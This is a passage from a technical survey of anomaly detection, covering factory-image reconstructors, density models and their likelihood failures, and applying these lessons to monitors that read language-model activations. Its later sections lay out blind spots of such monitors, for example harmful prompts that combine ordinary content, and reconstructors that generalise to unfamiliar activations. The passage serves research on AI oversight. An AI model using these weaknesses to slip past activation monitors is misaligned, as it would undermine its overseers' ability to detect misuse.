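Suppose the codebook for the pump example has two entries, (1.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1.5, 0), and the encoder and decoder leave the readings unchanged. This is the same rule as retrieving the nearest of two memory slots, so M again scores 1.125 and F 72.25, and the detector catches both. Quantization prevents the autoencoder from reconstructing points well in the gap between the groups or far out on the plane. However, normal points now score up to 0.25, and with the threshold there, the detector misses L,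 which scores 0.16.

Whether the detector catches the vibration fault now depends on the pump's pressure, which is unrelated to the fault. At pressure 1, the same vibration reading gives an error of 0.41 and triggers an alarm. If faulty pumps run at pressures spread evenly from 1 to 2, the detector catches 40 percent of them, while the linear autoencoder caught them all. More entries would reduce the problem. With $k$ evenly spaced entries per pump, normal errors reach at most $1/(4k^2)$, so any vibration reading above $1/(2k)$ triggers an alarm at every normal pressure. This vibration threshold is 0.5 with one entry per pump and 0.05 with ten.

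HVQ-Trans looks up each patch separately, so it can also miss an image whose patches look normal but are arranged wrongly, such as one with a part in the wrong place. The pump equivalent is to quantize each sensor by itself, with entries 0 and 1.5 for each pressure and 0 for vibration. The detector can then reconstruct (1.5, 1.5, 0), both pumps running at once, with no error, while the whole-reading codebook would give an error of 2.25. The encoder can reduce this risk because each patch's features carry some information about its surroundings. Even so, *LADMIM* (2024) uses HVQ-Trans only for structural defects, and trains a second model on the sequence of codebook entries to find these "logical" anomalies.

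If the codebook is too small, the network can also rebuild a normal product with another product's appearance, which raises a false alarm. *BoRAD* calls this mis-reconstruction. Its training method is meant to limit variation within each group of normal features while keeping the groups apart. It reaches 0.991 on MVTec-AD with no codebook lookup at test time.

### Dropout and looser targets

*Dinomaly* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024; presented at the vision conference CVPR in 2025) treats copying as a case of over-generalisation. A network trained to reconstruct many kinds of product also learns something about reconstructing things in general, including defects. The paper's method weakens the reconstructor in ways that impair its reconstruction of defects more than of normal patches.

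Dinomaly adds together features from the eight middle layers of DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. The sum passes through a small network with dropout, which sets a random 20 percent of the values to zero during training. This "noisy bottleneck" works without a short code. Much like UniAD's noise, it makes the decoder restore normal features from damaged ones.

The decoder uses linear attention, a faster form of attention that is poor at focusing on one place. Ordinary attention passes its match scores through an exponential function, which can turn a slightly better match into nearly all of the weight. Linear attention leaves out the exponential and computes

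$$\phi(Q)\big(\phi(K)^\top V\big)$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the layer's queries, keys and values, and $\phi$ makes every entry positive. The rank of the matrices shows why this hinders copying. Dinomaly divides a photograph into 784 patches, and in a transformer of this size each attention head normally uses vectors of 64 numbers. The matrix of attention weights, $\phi(Q)\phi(K)^\top$, then has rank at most 64, so it can't be the 784 by 784 identity matrix. Most vision researchers regard this lack of focus as a defect of linear attention. For a detector it is useful.

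Guo and colleagues also loosen the training target. The decoder has to match only two sums of the vision network's features, one over the four shallower layers and one over the four deeper ones, rather than each layer separately. They also reduce the influence of the best-reconstructed 90 percent of patches to a tenth, so training does less to perfect reconstructions that are already good.

| Design | MVTec-AD | VisA |
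|---|---|---|
| None of the changes | 0.984 | 0.958 |
| Dropout | 0.991 | 0.974 |
| Linear attention | 0.985 | 0.957 |
| Two summed targets | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| Reduced weight on easy patches | 0.990 | 0.969 |
| All four | 0.996 | 0.987 |

Linear attention by itself has almost no effect. One likely reason is that the residual connections in transformer layers let each patch's features bypass the attention step, so they can still be copied. Dropout damages the features before they reach either the attention step or the residual connection.

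The most surprising result is in the top row, where the detector scored 0.984 on MVTec-AD without any of the changes, well above UniAD with all its obstacles. Better features probably explain much of this. When Guo and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with other vision networks and kept the rest of Dinomaly, scores at full resolution ranged from 0.963 to 0.996. The choice of decoder mattered much less. Decoders with convolutions instead of attention scored 0.994 to 0.995, although You and colleagues considered convolutions especially prone to copying. Adding a neighbour mask to linear attention made no noticeable difference.

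### Separating the two errors

An AUROC can't tell an engineer whether a change worked by making defects harder to reconstruct or normal products easier. Zhang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection*, measured the two effects separately. Let $\rho_n$ be the average score of normal photographs, $\rho_a$ the average for abnormal ones, and $\sigma$ the spread of scores within each group. If both groups have Gaussian scores with the same spread, then

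$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_a - \rho_n}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A better reconstructor helps only if it widens the gap relative to the spread.

They tested this on Uni-Medical, a set of brain, liver and retina scans, with their own detector, CER, which uses masks of several sizes. Without the masks, the network reconstructed both healthy and diseased tissue better but separated them less well, an example of the identity shortcut. The average normal score fell from 0.0876 to 0.0742, the average abnormal score fell further, from 0.1191 to 0.0964, and the AUROC dropped from 0.877 to 0.841. The formula predicts AUROCs of 0.877 with the masks and 0.83 without them.

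A mask can also be too large. With a block of 25 by 25 patches, each patch had almost nothing left to draw on. The network then relied on its residual connections, which revived the copying that the mask was supposed to prevent, and it reconstructed both kinds of tissue more accurately than with a smaller mask.

Zhang and colleagues note that measuring $\rho_a$ requires labelled anomalies, so their method can diagnose a detector but can't train one.

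### Where the benchmarks are saturated

The latest detectors have little left to gain on the older factory datasets. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends Dinomaly and reports 0.999 on MVTec-AD. *FATE* (Wang, 2026) removes the decoder's access to the features it must reproduce, and predicts features in two middle layers of DINOv2 from a shallow layer and the three deepest ones. The deepest layers retain the photograph's general content but lose local detail, so they can't supply the details of a small defect. FATE trains a separate model for each product, which is easier than training one model for all of them. Real-IAD, the hardest dataset in the table, covers 30 products from five camera angles.

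| Detector | Model | MVTec-AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2022) | one for all | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.830 |
| HVQ-Trans (2023) | one for all | 0.980 | 0.932 | – |
| Dinomaly (2024) | one for all | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.893 |
| Dinomaly2 (2025) | one for all | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| CER (2026) | one for all | 0.997 | 0.989 | – |
| FATE (2026) | one per product | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.943 |

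UniAD's VisA score comes from a later comparison, and Lu and colleagues obtained 0.919 for it. On MVTec-AD, an average category has about 31 normal and 84 defective test photographs, which form roughly 2,600 pairs of one normal and one defective photograph. An AUROC of 0.999 means about three of these pairs are in the wrong order. Differences between the latest detectors therefore amount to a handful of pairs per category, and Guo and colleagues suggest that MVTec-AD and VisA may be close to saturation.

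Other datasets are much harder. Dinomaly2 scores 0.867 on Uni-Medical, where CER scores 0.876. It scores 0.845 on outdoor maintenance photographs and 0.848 on drone footage. Even the easy benchmark, MVTec-AD, becomes harder when the scene is less controlled. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version with the plain backgrounds replaced by random textures. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points on it, although the products and defects are the same.

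The published scores also average over products, so a detector can score well even if each product needs a different alarm threshold. Guo and colleagues propose a stricter test with a single threshold for all products. A monitor for a general-purpose language model would face a similar test, because the kind of conversation isn't known in advance.

### From products to prompts

The factory results are a direct warning for anyone who reconstructs language-model activations. Reconstructing a frozen network's features instead of pixels did not remove the identity shortcut, and a falling loss on normal data did not reveal it. Adding noise is the easiest remedy to transfer to activations, since only the choice of how much to add requires knowledge of the anomalies.

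Masking would probably transfer less well. A detector can predict a hidden patch of a bottle because all the bottles look alike. A name or number in ordinary text is often impossible to predict from the words around it, so a monitor that had to reconstruct masked activations would make large errors on normal text too. Activations at later tokens can also carry information about earlier ones, so masking a few positions might not hide their content.

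In factory inspection, every normal photograph shows one of a short, fixed list of products, but there is no such list for normal text. Even in factory inspection, scores can fall when one model has to cover more products. On Real-IAD, Dinomaly scored 0.920 with a separate model for each product and 0.893 with one model for all 30. HVQ-Trans can keep a separate codebook for each product because someone has labelled the training photographs. To do the same for a language model, someone would first have to decide what the classes were.

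Defects are also local. A scratch changes a few patches, and the image score comes from the most anomalous ones. Guo and colleagues limit Dinomaly to such defects and exclude "semantic" anomalies, where the object is of the wrong kind. A harmful request may contain no unusual token, which makes it more like two normal pumps running together than like a scratch. The closest test to this case in these papers uses CIFAR-10, treating five classes of photograph as normal and the other five as anomalies. UniAD averaged 0.872 and HVQ-Trans 0.878, far below their scores on factory defects.

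Whether something is anomalous can also depend on context. Guo and colleagues point out that a vehicle is normal on a highway but abnormal on a pedestrian path, so a single detector trained on both scenes may learn to reconstruct vehicles anywhere. Dinomaly2 subtracts a summary of the whole image from each patch's features, so the decoder receives different features for the same vehicle in each scene. A language-model monitor would need something similar to distinguish an administrator's network scan from an attacker's, but the summary would have to capture the user's purpose, which may not be clear from the conversation.

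*Codebook Features* (2023) builds codebooks into language models to make them easier to understand and control. It replaces the output of attention heads or feedforward blocks with a combination of a few codebook vectors. No published result appears to use these codebooks to detect anomalies, and a detector built on them would have gaps. The design adds several vectors together, which allows new combinations, and it leaves the residual stream unquantized, so unfamiliar information could bypass the codebooks.

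*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) uses "codebook" in a different sense, to mean a list of 13,811 known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The detector flags any new prompt whose embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, is close enough to that of a prompt on the list. It does a nearest-neighbour search over known attacks, without reconstructing anything or modelling normal text.

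## Density models on pixels and on learned representations

A density model learns a function $p(x)$, the likelihood of an input $x$, which should be high where normal data are plentiful and low elsewhere. Because $p(x)$ must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, the model can raise the likelihood of some inputs only by lowering that of others, so it can't take the identity shortcut. Density models of images nevertheless fail in much the same way as autoencoders. Monitors that read activations may avoid this failure if raw pixels cause it, but probably won't if the cause is learning from normal data alone.

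### House numbers and photographs

The best-known case comes from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a vector of the same size. Training makes these vectors resemble samples from a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood of an image is then

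$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Researchers often convert the result to bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on house numbers from SVHN. With 3,072 pixel values per image, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number has a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for a Glow detector on this pair. A Glow model trained on clothing images also gave higher density to handwritten digits,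 which averaged 1.83 bits per dimension, than to new clothing images, which averaged 2.96.

Other kinds of density model, including variational autoencoders, gave the same result. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because the gap was there throughout. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Finke and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with particle jets.

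Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to variance. Suppose the normal data and the anomalies have the same mean, with covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_a$. If the model is a Gaussian fitted to the normal data, the anomalies' average log-likelihood exceeds that of the normal data by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}(\Sigma - \Sigma_a)\big)$$

which is positive if the anomalies vary less in every direction. The researchers derive a similar approximation for a simplified Glow. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have nearly the same average pixel values, but SVHN varies less in all three colour channels. In their words, it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Making images greyer, which shrinks their variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets.

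### Simple images and predictable pixels

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that likelihood depends too much on how simple an image is. For example, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, at only 0.589 bits per dimension. The researchers estimate an image's complexity from how small a standard compressor such as PNG can make it, and use this estimate to correct the likelihood. A simple image then has to be more likely than its simplicity would predict to count as normal. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds the same influence of complexity in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images.

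Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied the layers of the flows to explain this failure. Each layer leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to shift and rescale the rest. An image gets a high likelihood if the layers can predict the changed pixels from the unchanged ones. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in any image, so a flow trained on clothing predicted the pixels of digits equally well.

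To remove this cue, Kirichenko and colleagues made each layer predict the whole top or bottom half of an image from the other half. The first layer predicted digits poorly, but later layers predicted them almost perfectly. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer had decoded it. This is close to an identity shortcut, even though the model is a valid density. Narrowing the networks that make the predictions improved detection, much as a bottleneck can in an autoencoder.

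The training loss therefore doesn't fully determine the probability a density model assigns to anomalies, just as it doesn't fully determine how well a reconstructor reproduces them. Unless the density model fits the training examples perfectly, it assigns some probability to other inputs, and moving that probability from one kind of anomaly to another leaves the loss unchanged. The architecture largely determines which anomalies receive it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that flows detected anomalies better when trained on high-level features extracted from images.

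### One Gaussian for two pumps

Two pumps are enough to produce the same failure without any pixels. A Gaussian fitted to the normal readings has its mean at (0.75, 0.75, 0). Its variance is 7/6 in the direction in which one pressure rises as the other falls, and only 1/24 in the direction in which both rise together. The vibration reading never varies, so its variance would be zero and $\Sigma$ would have no inverse. Suppose instead that the sensor has a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a reading $(x, y, z)$ is then

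$$D^2 = \frac{3(x-y)^2}{7} + 12\,(x+y-1.5)^2 + 100z^2$$

The table also shows a version that uses labels. It has a separate mean for each pump and one shared covariance matrix, and it measures the distance to the nearer mean. The normal points in the table have a vibration reading of 0.

| Point | One Gaussian | One mean per pump |
|---|---|---|
| Normal points | 0.93 to 4.71 | 0 to 6 |
| M (0.75, 0.75, 0) | 0 | 27 |
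| F (10, 0, 0) | 910 | 1,734 |
| L (1.5, 0, 0.4) | 17 | 16 |
| (10, −8.5, 0) | 147 | 3,468 |

The single Gaussian catches F, L and the extreme reading that the one-number autoencoder missed. Its density falls in every direction from the mean, so it can't extend a pattern outwards without limit. But M is at the mean and gets 0, the most normal score possible. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses the same example of one Gaussian fitted to two groups to argue that image models fail because they have the wrong shape for their data. Fitting a separate mean for each pump solves the problem here, but it requires knowing which pump each normal reading came from.

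Another remedy is to treat very high likelihoods as suspicious too. In a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, the centre has the highest density, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether likelihoods are typical of normal data. Such a test would catch M, which scores below 0.93, because no normal reading scores that low. It would miss both pumps running at 0.95, which scores 1.92 and is even farther from the nearest normal reading than M. The test has the same weakness on images. According to figures in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), it has an AUROC of 0.870 when separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN,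 but only 0.548 when separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, another set of photographs.

A density model that matched the pump data exactly would give M a density of zero, so the error here comes from the Gaussian. But a better model may not always fix the problem. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) cautions that the failures on images don't prove the models are badly calibrated, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work showing that anomalies can get higher likelihoods even under a perfect model.

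One reason is that density depends on the measurement scale. Suppose half of a sensor's normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 3. The lower range is twice as dense as the upper one. If an engineer stretches only the lower range to four times its width, it becomes half as dense as the upper one, although no reading has become less normal.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that ranking inputs by density is the best possible method when anomalies are spread evenly over the space. If normal inputs have density $p(x)$ and anomalies have density $q(x)$, ranking by the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ gives the highest achievable AUROC. When anomalies are evenly spread, $q$ is constant, so ranking by low $p(x)$ gives the same order. House numbers are far from evenly spread over the space of possible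 images. A learned representation changes the coordinates, so it might spread anomalies more evenly, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Densities on learned features

Likelihood works much better on some non-image data. Kim and colleagues tested a flow on 47 tables of measurements, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of 14 detectors. They attribute this to the tables having fewer dimensions than images, and weaker correlations than those between neighbouring pixels. They also find the likelihood paradox rare in tables, but they count it only when most other detectors beat the flow by a clear margin. They therefore didn't count a table on which the flow scored below 0.5, because most of the other detectors also scored that low.

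The same flow did well on the features of some images and texts. It scored 0.953 on features of CIFAR-10 images and 0.910 on features of factory photographs from MVTec-AD. On features of film reviews it scored 0.501, which is no better than guessing. Using learned features therefore doesn't help if they hardly distinguish normal examples from anomalies.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) tests the pixel explanation directly by fitting a diffusion model to the features of a frozen image encoder. The noise the model predicts at each point gives the direction in which the density rises, and following these directions from the input to pure noise gives the likelihood. On features, the model assigned CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers, which is the right order. The researchers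 conclude that likelihood is not inherently flawed and that it fails because of properties of image space.

Järve and colleagues ran a similar test with the encoder ResNet-18, which summarises each image in 512 numbers. They trained a diffusion model on these features and calculated three scores. The first is the likelihood. The second is the Gaussian density of the input after the model has turned it into noise. For the third, they give the model each of the encoder's five most likely classes in turn, and rate the input as more normal if one class makes added noise clearly easier to predict than the others do. The table compares these scores with a Gaussian that ignores correlations and with a nearest-neighbour detector. ImageNet-200 contains 200 classes of photographs. "Near" anomalies resemble the normal images more closely than "far" ones do.

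| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Density of the noise endpoint | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Class-based diffusion loss | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Gaussian without correlations | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

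On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model nearly matched the nearest-neighbour detector and far outperformed the Gaussian. Its likelihood scored 0.933 with SVHN as the anomalies. On ImageNet-200, both densities did worse than the Gaussian. The likelihood barely beat guessing on near anomalies, where the class-based loss nearly matched the nearest-neighbour detector. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or trained too briefly for 200 classes.

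### A global distance and a local score

Barkley and colleagues asked how much the choice of detector matters as encoders improve. They compared two detectors on 59 pairings of a frozen model with a test, 51 in vision and eight in language. Neither used class labels or fine-tuning. One was the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all normal representations, with a small constant added to the variances. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the representations and measures the shape of the density around each input. With $s(z)$ for the gradient of the log-density at $z$, it computes

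$$T(z) = \frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

which compares the steepness of the log-density with its curvature. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and $T(z) = \|z\|^2/d$. Typical samples have values close to 1, and the centre has a value of 0. ReSCOPED flags values that are rare among normal data, whether high or low, so it can also flag inputs that are too central.

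The vision tests included DINOv3, a successor to the DINOv2 network that Dinomaly uses. A diffusion model's likelihood on pixels had an AUROC of 0.091 for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN. On features from the middle-sized DINOv3, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.990 and ReSCOPED had 0.968.

ImageNet-200 with near anomalies was harder. With the smallest DINOv3, the distance averaged 0.707 and ReSCOPED 0.614. With the middle-sized network, ReSCOPED scored higher, at 0.834 compared with 0.797 for the distance. With the largest, the two were almost equal, at 0.887 for the distance and 0.882 for ReSCOPED.

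For the language tests, Barkley and colleagues averaged a model's activations over all the tokens in each text. One test, CLINC150, uses requests to a virtual assistant as normal data and requests outside the assistant's scope as anomalies. The other uses film reviews from SST as normal data and texts from other collections as anomalies. They used the language model BERT and three sizes of the newer Qwen3.

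| Model | CLINC150, distance | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, distance | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The two detectors again performed similarly in the largest model. Anomalies were not always easier to find in bigger models, however. The best result on film reviews came from BERT with the plain distance, and ReSCOPED did far worse than the distance on the same activations.

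Either detector can run before the model starts to answer. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt on Qwen3-4B. It can also score a prompt as it grows, although the scores are unstable over the first few tokens. Researchers have also tried normalizing flows on language models, and Luo and colleagues have trained a diffusion model on language model activations.

### Denoising features

A diffusion model can also provide an error score. In *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) take features from five stages of a frozen image network and average each over the image to get 720 numbers. They add noise to these numbers, have a diffusion model remove it, and compare the result with the originals. They also test an autoencoder built from almost the same network. The scores below are averages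 over seven sets of anomalies for CIFAR-10 and four for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 normal | CelebA normal |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion on pixels | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| Autoencoder on features | 0.812 | 0.417 |
| Diffusion on features, squared error | 0.988 | 0.9997 |
| Diffusion on features, cosine similarity | 0.997 | 0.9998 |

Using features was not enough to make the autoencoder detect anomalies well. It did worse than guessing on CelebA and scored only 0.577 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Its internal layers were wider than its input, so its size did not prevent it from copying the input. A variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its code, averaged 0.968 on the CIFAR-10 features, so the gain may come more from noise in general than from diffusion.

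Detection depends heavily on the amount of noise. With very little noise, the diffusion model reconstructed normal and abnormal features equally well. Detection was best after about three to ten of the 100 noise steps and declined after that. Yang and colleagues found this range by testing on anomalies. Barkley and colleagues instead chose one noise level using a single pair of image datasets and kept it for all their other tests, including those on language.

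The pump example shows why training with too little or too much noise fails. Given slightly noisy readings, an ideal denoiser moves M towards the end of one of the normal groups, which gives a squared error of about 0.625. But a real network trained with almost no noise can do nearly as well on normal data by returning its input unchanged, and then M has almost no error. With overwhelming noise, the input carries no information, so the best guess is always the mean of the normal data. That mean is M, so M again has no error, while the normal point (1.5, 0, 0) has an error of 1.125.

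Anomalies that resembled normal data were still difficult to detect. The squared-error score was 0.875 with CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as abnormal, and 0.705 with the two swapped. Some of the near-perfect results may reflect differences in resolution between datasets. To avoid this, Barkley and colleagues shrank their small-image datasets to the same resolution before testing.

### When a simple distance is enough

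Encoders are easiest to compare on near anomalies from ImageNet-200, where Järve and colleagues' Gaussian scored 0.709 on ResNet-18 features. Barkley and colleagues' distance, which also accounts for correlations, scored almost the same on the smallest DINOv3 model but 0.887 on the largest, so a better encoder improved detection without any change to the detector.

The distance works if the encoder moves unfamiliar inputs outwards. In one of Barkley and colleagues' tests, larger DINOv3 models spread the normal data more widely but moved anomalies even farther out. Those anomalies behave like F or L. If the encoder is weaker or the normal data form separate groups, a local score or nearest neighbours may do better, though a local score did much worse on the film reviews.

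Detectors that use strong features still have trouble with simple images. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that leading feature-based detectors do unexpectedly badly on digits, textures and sensor noise. In Barkley and colleagues' results, the distance separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of only 0.761 on the original DINO and 0.829 on DINOv2. Across the three sizes of DINOv3, the AUROC fell slightly as the network grew, from 0.997 to 0.983.

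Combinations of familiar material are harder to detect in a language model's representations. Qwen3-4B's representation has 2,560 numbers. If normal representations followed a Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distances would average 2,560, with a standard deviation of about 72. The average of two unrelated normal representations would typically score about 1,280, so a detector that flags only large distances would rate this average as more normal than practically any real input. A detector that also flagged unusually small distances would catch it easily in this idealised case. But real activations are not Gaussian, and a harmful prompt that combines two ordinary subjects need not produce the average of their representations. The language tests don't show how often it does, because their anomalies are off-topic requests and texts from other sources.

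## Language model reconstructors outside their training data

Several research groups have tested reconstructors on language model activations from outside their training data. Good SAEs are expensive to train, and the groups wanted to know whether they could reuse one after the model had changed. They therefore counted low error on unfamiliar activations as a success, but the same low error could cause a monitor that flags high error to miss anomalies. None of these groups set a threshold or measured how well the error separates normal activations from abnormal ones, so their results are only indirect evidence about monitors.

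### From base model to chat model

A chat model starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Further training on instructions and answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, nearly all trained on base models. The project used over 20 percent of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, which explains the interest in reusing these SAEs on instruction-tuned models.

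The researchers measure reconstruction quality in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained is the average reconstruction error divided by the error of a reconstructor that always outputs the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the mean. The added loss is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the researchers replace its activation with the reconstruction.

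One test of reuse compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model with SAEs trained on its instruction-tuned version, which has 9 billion parameters. Both sets reconstructed the instruction-tuned model's activations on 1,024 responses it had written. The base-model SAEs added almost as little to the model's loss as the others did. They also left a reasonably small fraction of the variance unexplained, though the gap was wider on this measure.

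As an explanation, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that further training may change how strongly the model uses its existing features and add some chat-specific features that have less effect on next-token prediction. The new features would then be the only ones a base-model SAE fails to reconstruct. An error score would respond to them, much as the pump detector responds to L, but not to a familiar feature at an unfamiliar strength, as in F.

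SAEs trained on one model don't always work on another. Those trained on the first version of Gemma 2B failed on its chat version, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project on models tuned for coding and mathematics, links successful transfer to how similar the two models' activations are. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAEs between models of different sizes by fitting an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) from one model's activations to the other's. They concluded that small and large models represent text in very similar ways.

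An SAE may therefore transfer well because the new activations are hardly unusual, which leaves no anomaly to miss, or because it generalises to activations that are different, which is the failure that matters for a monitor. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a model can learn to hold conversations and refuse requests without its activations becoming much harder to reconstruct.

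Other tests in *Gemma Scope* show that reconstruction error varies for reasons unrelated to harm. It is close to zero for the first few tokens of a text and then climbs. In the residual stream, it keeps rising for some time before levelling off. The SAEs added the least loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mainly on English. If reconstruction error follows the same pattern as the added loss, an alarm with a single threshold would flag non-English text and the later parts of documents more often than short English texts.

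### Noise as the bottleneck

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from a middle layer of Meta's Llama 8B, collected as Llama processed ordinary web text. The diffusion model processes each token's activation separately from those of neighbouring tokens.

Training starts by rescaling each activation so that every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Call the result $z_0$. The program draws a vector $\epsilon$ of standard Gaussian noise and a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the activation with the noise:

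$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and has to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction that leads from the activation to the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. Once trained, it can follow the direction backwards. From a mixture at noise level $t$, it moves to a slightly lower level $t'$ by computing

$$z_{t'} = z_t + \hat{u}\,(t'-t)$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the predicted direction. Because $t'$ is smaller than $t$, this step removes a little noise. Starting from pure noise at $t=1$, the network generates an entirely new activation.

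Luo and colleagues reconstruct an existing activation by mixing it with an equal weight of noise ($t = 0.5$), then removing the noise in about 20 small steps. The noise acts as the bottleneck because it hides some of the activation's detail, which the network must fill in from what it has learned about ordinary activations. With less noise, the output stays closer to the input.

Luo and colleagues compared this model with an SAE that other researchers had trained, measuring the loss that each adds on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 8B. Both reconstructors had been trained only on activations from the base version.

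| Reconstructor | Added loss, base model | Added loss, instruction-tuned model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.1976 | 0.2224 | 13% |
| Diffusion model | 0.0513 | 0.0860 | 68% |

Luo and colleagues call the degradation minor. The diffusion model remains far better than the SAE on the instruction-tuned model, although its added loss grows by a larger percentage than the SAE's. The test is mild, however, because both language models read the same kind of ordinary web text, in passages of at most 128 tokens.

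Whether a detector could pick up such increases depends on how much its scores vary between inputs, which these averages don't measure. Suppose a detector's scores were Gaussian, rose by the same percentages, and had a standard deviation of half the average score on the base model. The formula that Zhang and colleagues applied to medical scans would then give an AUROC of 0.57 for the SAE and 0.83 for the diffusion model. These figures are only an illustration, because the standard deviation is made up and added loss is not an error score, but they show that a better reconstructor could also be a more sensitive detector.

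Reconstruction error can also differ from added loss in how it ranks reconstructions. Luo and colleagues suspect that SAE reconstructions stray from the region where natural activations lie, whereas the diffusion model returns natural activations that differ slightly from the originals. A reconstruction that is a natural activation can be some distance from its input and still do little harm to the language model's predictions.

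Luo et al. mention that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but they did not test this. They found that the training loss falls predictably with more computation, and that the gap to its estimated minimum halves with every 60-fold increase. But the factory anomaly detectors in You et al. got worse as their loss fell, so a larger diffusion model would not necessarily detect unusual activations better.

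### Cleaning up an evil persona

The main use of this diffusion model is to repair activations that researchers have altered on purpose. In activation steering, a researcher adds a vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its tone more positive. Adding a large vector produces activations that the language model would never compute by itself, and its text becomes repetitive or incoherent. Luo and colleagues mix the altered activation with noise, use the diffusion model to remove the noise, and let the language model continue from the result.

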